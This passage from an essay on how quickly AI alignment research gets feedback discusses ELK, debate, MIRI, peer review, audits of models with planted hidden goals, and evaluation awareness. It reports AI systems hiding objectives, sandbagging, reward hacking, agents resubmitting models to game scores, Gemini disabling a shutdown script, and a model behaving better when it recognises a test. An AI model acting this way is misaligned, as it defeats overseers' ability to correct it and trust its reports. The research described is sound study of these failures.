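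When he can't find a failure story, he makes the method more precise, which gives him more to attack. If a precise method still survives, he thinks someone should build and test it. If every method fails and he has no new ideas, he looks for what the failures have in common, in the hope of explaining why the problem may be impossible. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method he couldn't break. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

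The delay in this loop is very short. Christiano expected to iterate faster than an experimenter because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. The validity of this feedback is harder to judge, because someone has to decide which failure stories are plausible. He compared this to early cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. But he conceded that a computer scientist who finds a hard case for an algorithm can write it out in full, while nobody can write out a whole future in which an AI misbehaves.

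An exchange under the post shows that an objection can be raised early but take much longer to assess. Rohin Shah, by then an alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new method. Shah recalled that around 2016 people had already raised a version of the problem with AI assistants, asking how a team in which each member knows only one language could translate between two. Christiano replied that he had probably always had a failure story for that approach, but had still thought until mid-2017 that it might work without too many big changes.

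### The diamond and the camera

The best-documented use of this method is ARC's work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it has worked out about the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose forecasts look good. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the forecast would look perfect. But the predictor must somehow have represented the trick to forecast the picture. ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

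The obvious approach, training the reporter on simple cases in which people know the answer, may not keep it honest in hard ones. ARC's counterexample involves two possible reporters. One translates what the predictor has worked out into terms that people understand. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. As long as the person is right in every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If people make a mistake in the training answers, the second reporter scores better, because it copies the mistake. When the thief's trick is too subtle for people to spot, the first reports the theft and the second reports that the diamond is safe.

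In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose better approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that ARC would have to think of a new one to break it. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid $70,000 to eight of them. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it eventually received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

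Some entrants noticed that the dishonest reporter gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, whatever happened, so they proposed rewarding reporters for more varied answers. ARC replied that a reporter could vary its answers without being honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen world that fits the video. Since ARC had already listed this kind of cheating, the best of these entries got an honorable mention.

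Another group proposed training the reporter to give answers that help a second AI with some task, reasoning that true answers would be the most useful. But the reporter could pass messages to the second AI through its choice of words. Entrants anticipated this and suggested keeping the answers short and checking them against each other. To break the improved version, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide messages in its answers about details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Details about the moon are easy to exclude, but ARC thought that less obvious ones would remain, particularly where someone might have tampered with the sensors. ARC awarded prizes because it considered this a substantive extra assumption about the world.

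A third proposal used a series of thefts in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera, starting at one second and halving the time with each theft. By the tenth, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter should describe the ninth and tenth thefts in almost the same way, but one that imitates a human viewer would suddenly change its answer from "stolen" to "safe". The entrants therefore proposed penalising any reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only a little. ARC had difficulty with how to measure a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely alters the predictor but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest reporter's answers would change more sharply than a dishonest one's.

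### What survives a counterexample

A good counterexample from ARC shows only that a training method comes with no guarantee, because the method would reward the wrong reporter for at least one possible AI. It doesn't show that the method would fail on the AI systems people actually build. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that they ruled out methods based on test cases regardless of how likely those cases were. Some of the counterexamples were also uncertain. For example, one proposal would compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could not work out what a human viewer would believe. ARC's counterexample was a form of cheating that it admitted might take too much computation to be possible.

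A method's survival is even weaker evidence, because the method may be sound or the people trying to break it may have missed something. Christiano didn't expect ever to have a proof of safety. He thought the best case would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. Those failed attempts are stronger evidence if the critics differ from one another. Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that most of the 197 proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. ARC may have already explored the possible approaches thoroughly. But the entrants had all read the same long report before they started, so their agreement may only reflect a shared starting point, as with fellows who learned about AI from the same few writers.

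The contest also suggests how judges of this work perform under good conditions. They knew the problem better than anyone and worked from published rules and a list of known counterexamples. They still said that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. But ARC also published the reasoning behind its main counterexamples, so an entrant who disagreed could examine the supposed flaw herself, which a bare score wouldn't have allowed.

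In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues predicted that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. That was a useful commitment, though no outsider could have scored it precisely. In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center released a paper on reasoning about quantities assumed to be independent, which it called an open problem central to its current approach. Moving to a more basic problem can be a sign of progress or that the original problem is out of reach, and it would have been hard to tell which from the announcement.

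### Debate, from 2018 to 2025

A proof seems to offer better feedback than a failure story because other people can check each step. But that checking leaves some things out, as the history of one alignment proposal shows. In May 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published *AI safety via debate*, which proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges, even when the person couldn't answer the question alone. The judge need not follow the whole argument. Each debater attacks the weakest step it can find in the other's case, until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle.

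The paper supported this with a theorem about an idealised judge who has limited time. Given a complete written proof, the judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, which includes many hard puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect debaters argue before the judge, the judge can correctly answer every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. The paper also reports an experiment in which debate was used to identify handwritten digits in pictures. A program that saw only six pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two opposing debaters chose the pixels.

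In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes's team had been running debates between people on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a false conclusion in which no one could locate the mistake. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but doesn't know which step to attack. If she picks one at random, she has one chance in a thousand of exposing the error. The judge can't tell her apart from a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument, because both would insist there is a flaw and fail to find it.

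This problem took about two and a half years to surface. The 2018 theorem was still true, but it assumed perfect debaters, who would always find the bad step, and the problem arose when it was applied to debaters with limited abilities. Any reader could have questioned that assumption in 2018, but the problem's seriousness only became clear when people played the game and lost arguments they should have won. These experiments were cheap, didn't need advanced AI, and showed the theory's weak point better than checking the proof would have.

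The repair took longer. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate that reduced the work an honest debater has to do, but obfuscation remained a problem. In June 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim.

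The estimator no longer has to find the bad step. In the example with 1,000 steps, it could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. A prover that can't identify which steps are sound will have trouble showing that any single estimate is unfair.

The same arithmetic shows where the new protocol is vulnerable. If each step has a 99.99% probability of being right, the chance that the whole argument is right rises to 90%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, which no one could reliably defend, would therefore change the verdict. To address this, the 2025 theorem includes a stability assumption, which restricts it to questions whose answers don't depend on such small differences. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety meet this condition. It took researchers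 four and a half years from the problem's publication to replace an assumption known to fail with one that might hold.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, had much less to test its ideas against than the debate researchers, who at least had a game that people could play. In December 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published MIRI's technical research agenda. They argued that humanity lacked a basic theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave, and that without one nobody could be confident that a very intelligent machine was safe. One open problem was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove.

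In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a strong answer to that problem. Their algorithm assigns probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Other mathematicians could check the proof, but they had no comparable way to check whether anyone would need the result to build a safe AI, and MIRI's case for its agenda depended on that.

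MIRI started new research projects in 2017 and announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that these projects had largely failed. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them the organisation's main effort. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025.

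MIRI took more than three years to conclude that the 2017 projects had failed, and nine years to go from publishing its agenda to ranking research below communication. Both times it relied mainly on its leaders' judgement of how the work was going and on the speed at which AI was improving. No theorem had turned out to be false. Because the later projects were private, outsiders couldn't notice the problem sooner or check whether the leaders were right to stop. MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure, since it could have gone on publishing sound theorems for a long time without anyone proving it wrong. The case also fits poorly with the feedback-loop objection, because a group with long experience of conceptual research moved towards movement building, and its stated reason was that research would take too long.

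### How far reviewers agree

When neither an experiment nor a proof can settle whether a piece of work matters, researchers and funders rely on what other experts think of it. Wentworth warns that people who know little about software can't tell good programmers from bad ones, and he suspects the same is true in most fields. If we can't tell when we have chosen the wrong expert, we can't improve the choice by trial and error.

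The best measurements of expert agreement in a neighbouring field come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Because most submissions are rejected, even committees that decided at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on only about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

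Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The researchers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again, and concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the process more arbitrary. This matters to anyone who awards a small number of grants or fellowships, because choosing the best of many good candidates is harder than removing the weak ones.

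Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They found no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

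In the earlier model, a reviewer whose scores are half subjective has a reliability of 0.5. The average of three such reviewers would correlate with a paper's true value at 0.87 × r, and the average of ten at 0.95 × r, where r is the correlation between the reviewers' shared standard and that value. So a funder can remove most of the noise quite cheaply by averaging several reviews, but averaging won't correct a mistaken preference that the whole field shares.

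Conceptual alignment research may do worse than these figures, because its reviewers often have no experimental results and have to judge whether a problem is worth solving. But it can do better when a reviewer's objection is specific. A reader who finds the step where a proof fails can usually convince the paper's author, even if two committees would disagree about whether the paper is important.

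Researchers disagree even about which kinds of work to pursue. In 2024 Euan McLean published interviews with 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They were most excited about directions including interpretability, tests of how models behave, and governance research. They thought the field's mistakes included relying too much on theoretical argument and being too insular. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion across the field, but McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. An organiser who asks several respected researchers where to send her fellows could easily get conflicting advice.

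Careful argument doesn't always remove such disagreements. In a comment on Christiano's description of his method, Yudkowsky objected to the claim that a deceptive AI would be an extreme and somewhat strange failure, because he considered it the default result of any simple method anyone could then write down. Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He compared the problem to a computer that starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger, which is likely if the programming is careless but which good programming should prevent. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about new alignment methods, but he attributed more of their disagreement to his belief that "winging it" was much more likely to work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. No proof about training methods could have settled that, because it is a forecast about how developers and their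 AI systems will behave over many years.

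## Controlled experiments in empirical safety research

Researchers who experiment on existing models can plant an answer for an investigator to find, so they can soon tell whether the investigator has found it. Christiano and Yudkowsky, by contrast, had no answer to check their forecasts against.

### Finding what someone else has hidden

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and then trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. In a similar experiment, Jordan Taylor and colleagues included models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Seeing only the models' outputs was not enough to identify them.

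A team that fails a planted-answer test can't easily explain the failure away. But four teams are a small sample, and people who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead of human investigators in *AuditBench*, and 56 models instead of one.

Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any guess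 was right. They ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best text-based ones. A tool meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made them report faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

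The results depended heavily on how the organisers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Nine of the twelve additional tools made the agent do worse on those harder models, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that had built only the easier models would have received quick, repeatable but misleading evidence that its tools worked, and nobody knows which models an AI with a real hidden goal would resemble.

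Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a quicker test of their own had limits. Running a full set of audits for every change to a tool was impractical, so they checked whether the tool's output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent. For example, one of the models with a planted behaviour cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity gave a correct clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

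Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than goals that emerge by accident, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave readable traces in its internal activity. A commenter in a forum discussion of interpretability also cautioned that writing the first words of a model's answer for it may work today only because models don't check for this. The commenter suggested testing this by building models that have been taught about the technique. Researchers can keep making their tests harder in this way, but they can only build in the defences they have thought of.

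### Ten failures with ready-made scores

To fix a fault, a researcher needs a score that improves as the fault shrinks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring). The failures included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the other agents and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

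For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by improving one score and neglecting the rest. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its geometric mean would be zero, though its ordinary average would be 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

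For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

This does not show that the agents are better researchers. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues give these reasons for not treating the result as a direct comparison.

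The comparison is more useful as an illustration of feedback. Experienced people who had no results to learn from did worse than agents that got results steadily. People and agents differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from feedback, but a second experiment suggests that feedback mattered a good deal. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in another 30, and both groups of runs reached similar scores. A good starting point seems to matter less when agents can test a new method about every half hour.

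Frequent scoring also encouraged the agents to cheat. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A researcher who tries many small variations and reports the best one benefits from the same luck without intending to.

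In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% on simulated audits covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is very fast feedback, but it covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when an AI works for days, because each attempt would take much longer. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". Critics of movement building make a similar argument, that feedback is harder to obtain in recruiting than in research.

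*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard for people to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading developers to wrongly believe they have succeeded. A planted answer or a benchmark helps catch only the errors it covers.

### Research without a ready-made score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit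 for calls to AI models, and extra computing power. The graders rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. They were much worse at interpreting the results and gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

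Both agents had AI reviewers read successive drafts, and in about fifteen rounds of revision their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't reconsider their approach. The human graders later made many of the same criticisms but treated a few as fatal, while the AI reviewers had listed those few among many minor complaints. More reviews would probably not have helped, because the agents couldn't tell which complaints were reasons to start again.

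Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. A rerun of one question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test the AI reviewers on, so they could not rule out that the reviewers reject everything.

The graders could judge the work in depth because they had spent months on the same questions, and the grading took days. Without an automatic score, empirical researchers depend on slow expert judgement, much as conceptual researchers do.

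### Could the researchers have guessed?

Experiments are worth waiting for only if they tell researchers something they couldn't have predicted. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could predict results. They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing and chose 45 difficult pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Five experts judged which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks, spending about nine minutes per pair.

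The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to the same questions, which inflates the figure. The experts also didn't agree much with each other. On average, they sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

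Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a system for finding related papers. The combined system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs. Random guessing would get between 16 and 29 right about 19 times in 20, so this small set can't show much about the system by itself. But the system was also right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which luck can't plausibly explain. The same model without the training scored close to chance.

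Later work also suggests that experimental results provide information that reasoning alone doesn't. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments that used over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. When language models had knowledge from earlier experiments, their rankings of untried changes in the same setting improved by 0.27 on a correlation scale. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that small models trained on past outcomes matched or outperformed leading models, although the study covered only language processing.

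This is good evidence for the proxy version of the feedback-loop objection, which says that research has better stand-ins for the outcome than movement building. An experimenter whose hunches are close to chance will learn a lot by running the experiment, whereas someone who can't run it may keep the same mistaken hunch for years. But experiments aren't always quick. Wen and colleagues also used a set of unpublished ideas that took other researchers an average of 103 hours of work each to try out.

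These studies tested whether people could predict benchmark scores. Predicting which line of research will make AI safer is a different task, because the method that scores highest on a benchmark may contribute nothing to safety. Organisers can also learn by recording their predictions about applicants, but they wait years for the results, while experimenters wait days or weeks.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

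Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has said it spent much of 2024 improving a score from which it learned little. The team was working on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to make a language model's internal activity readable. While a model processes text, its activity at any point is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as a mention of government regulation.

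The team compared designs by the number of features in use at once and the error in the rebuilt list. Using fewer features makes the result easier to read but usually increases the error, so a better design had a lower error for the same number of features. Researchers could measure both for every network they trained. But zero error was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features could be trusted, or how much a small reduction mattered.

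Interest in sparse autoencoders had grown after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. The team hoped they would give a readable account of any activity inside a model. In December 2025, it said that in the first six months after that paper it had learned little about whether they would. Researchers had shown that the method still worked on the largest models and had reduced its error.

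The team learned much more when it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The tools also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model. The autoencoders did help researchers notice things they weren't looking for, such as that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for this kind of exploration but did not justify the field's level of investment, and gave them a lower priority.

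Sheshadri and colleagues found much the same in their audits. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little overall, but on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

In terms of the earlier model of speed and validity, the team measured a proxy often but had no estimate of r. A long-standing sceptic of interpretability commented that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and that he had left interpretability out of a list of safety problems for this reason. He may have been right, but the team thinks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion confidently without testing the tools on practical tasks.

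The team now advises researchers to choose a task before starting a focused project, and to ask whether succeeding at it would convince them that they had made progress on their larger goal. It aims to get good evidence within two weeks about whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if there is no early evidence that it is.

A quick test can settle why a model behaved as it did. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this by telling it plainly that shutting down took priority, and it then always complied.

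### A score of zero

In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Part of the reason was evaluation awareness: the model could often recognise a test and behaved better when it did. Researchers identified the internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

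Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes one of the scenarios, a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The emails activated internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness.

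The 8% isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour either. The subtraction removed only part of the recognition, and it may have changed the model in other ways. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* notes that the effect doesn't require deliberate deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with the recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier models, so some of the improvement was probably real, but the standard test couldn't show how much.

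According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that a model misbehaved more when they removed its awareness of being tested. As its title suggests, the paper is about the opposite error, in which models misbehave to please the researchers. If they do, a test could exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

Researchers can't solve this just by making models mention tests less often. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a fall in the total number of mentions isn't a reliable goal, because models think about tests in different ways that affect behaviour differently. The problem has also grown since 2025. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicions that it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.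 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

Sonnet 4.5 provides evidence both for and against the claim that alignment research gets faster feedback than movement building. A test can become less valid as models improve, and its scores will then rise anyway. But the researchers discovered the problem before release because they could alter the model and run the same test again. An organiser whose alumni give flattering survey answers can't remove their wish to please her and repeat the survey.

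### Scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can also measure something real that would have improved without any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety scores follow a model's general ability. They combined the results of a wide range of models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. For the chat models, this dimension captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated

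capability correlation = correlation across models (capability score, safety score),

where a high value means that the more capable models also tend to rank higher on the safety test.

Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. MT-Bench, which people used to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, higher than the average of 67.5% between the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

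This is the counterfactual problem again, since a researcher who fixes a fault that larger models would have fixed a year later has done less than her benchmark suggests. But the correlation can't show that the fault was unimportant. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good either, since it could be testing something irrelevant to safety.

Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, so their figures may not hold for current ones. They recommended reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after about half an hour of training, so a higher score can't come from a larger model. But they checked general abilities only for damage, which wouldn't reveal a method that improved the safety scores by making the model more capable.

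### The charge that researchers choose easy problems

John Wentworth thinks quick results have drawn most of the field to the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob is visibly making progress on something, but it is very hard to tell whether that progress matters.

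An example with invented numbers shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose that 50 researchers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year funders renew only those who have results. If 10% of the researchers on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results in any given year, then after two years about 32 remain on the easy problems and probably none, or at most one or two, on the hard ones. This would happen even if everyone judged the value of the problems correctly, because funders consider only results. Renewing fellowships according to attendance would have the same effect on movement building.

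Wentworth also describes a researcher who glimpses the real difficulty, finds no way to approach it, and turns back to something easier. He blames much of this on the student clubs that recruit for the field, because the undergraduates they attract lack the technical skill to make progress on its hardest problems. He would prefer recruits with roughly the skill of a physics PhD. If he is right, recruiters and researchers have made the same mistake, and the researchers' quick results have helped to hide it.

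He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, links to other arguments, and explains how this could have come about. He admits that under his model the easy problems might be the right ones.

Richard Ngo made a related complaint in a comment on the DeepMind team's account, though he said it applied more to other parts of the field than to this team. He thought a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer tried to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem. He also doubted that people can plan important discoveries by working backwards from their effects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had only considered plans likely to produce results within ten years.

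Rohin Shah and others disagreed. One reply was that many people sincerely expect modest measures to reduce the risk substantially and have not given up. Another was that the great majority of progress comes from small steps, so anyone who thinks small steps could be enough should generally favour them.

Nanda's team granted that the most important insights might come from open-ended work and that its two-week limit might sacrifice some of them. It wanted part of the field to work that way. But it thought researchers enjoy open-ended work and already do too much of it, and that they more often persist too long with a failing idea than give up too soon. It also pointed out that people can use short deadlines on hard problems by trying one approach for two weeks and then another. Alice could have done this, although after two weeks without progress she wouldn't have known whether the approach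 was wrong or just slow.

The experiments can partly test whether success on easy problems carries over to harder ones. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that helped with the easy models often made things worse on the harder ones, which supports Wentworth's argument. But the researchers learned this because they had also built the harder models. If a problem is too hard for anyone to build even a rough version of it, fast experiments can't show whether the field is neglecting it. Wentworth believes the most important problems are this hard.

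| Test | Delay | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing models with planted behaviours | One short run by an AI agent | Whether an investigator can find a known fault | Whether she would find a fault that nobody planted |
| Automated work on ten failures | About 30 minutes of training per method; 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea | Whether a method reduces a failure that people can already measure | Failures with no benchmark, and whether the gains last |
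| Open-ended questions graded by the original authors | Six days of work, then days of review | Whether experts on the question accept the answer | Whether the question matters for safety |
| Trying out a new research idea | About 103 hours of work in one set of ideas | Which idea scores higher, which experts could hardly predict | Whether a higher score lowers the risk |
| Rebuilding error of a sparse autoencoder | Each time researchers train a new one | Whether a design loses less information | Whether the features are useful for anything |
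| A practical task for an interpretability tool | Two weeks, as a target | Whether the tool beats simpler methods on that task | Whether the task resembles the future problem |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Before the model's release | Whether a good score depends on recognising the test | How the model behaves in real use |
| Correlation with capability | As soon as scores for many models exist | Whether a safety score rises with general ability | Whether the benchmark measures a real danger |

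## Surveys and trials of recruitment, training and outreach

Alignment researchers can change a model and rerun a test, but organisers can't run a fellowship twice on the same students. They see results weeks, months and years after the course, and have to work out how much the course contributed to each one.

### From the last session to the first job

The earliest signals are attendance and satisfaction. Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, has 129 alumni, and its fellows rate the programme's quality 8.8 out of 10. Pivotal cautions that satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed" and are not the same as research impact. A low score would still be useful, because fellows who disliked a course probably got little from it, but a high score could result from good mentoring or from something unrelated to research, such as the food.

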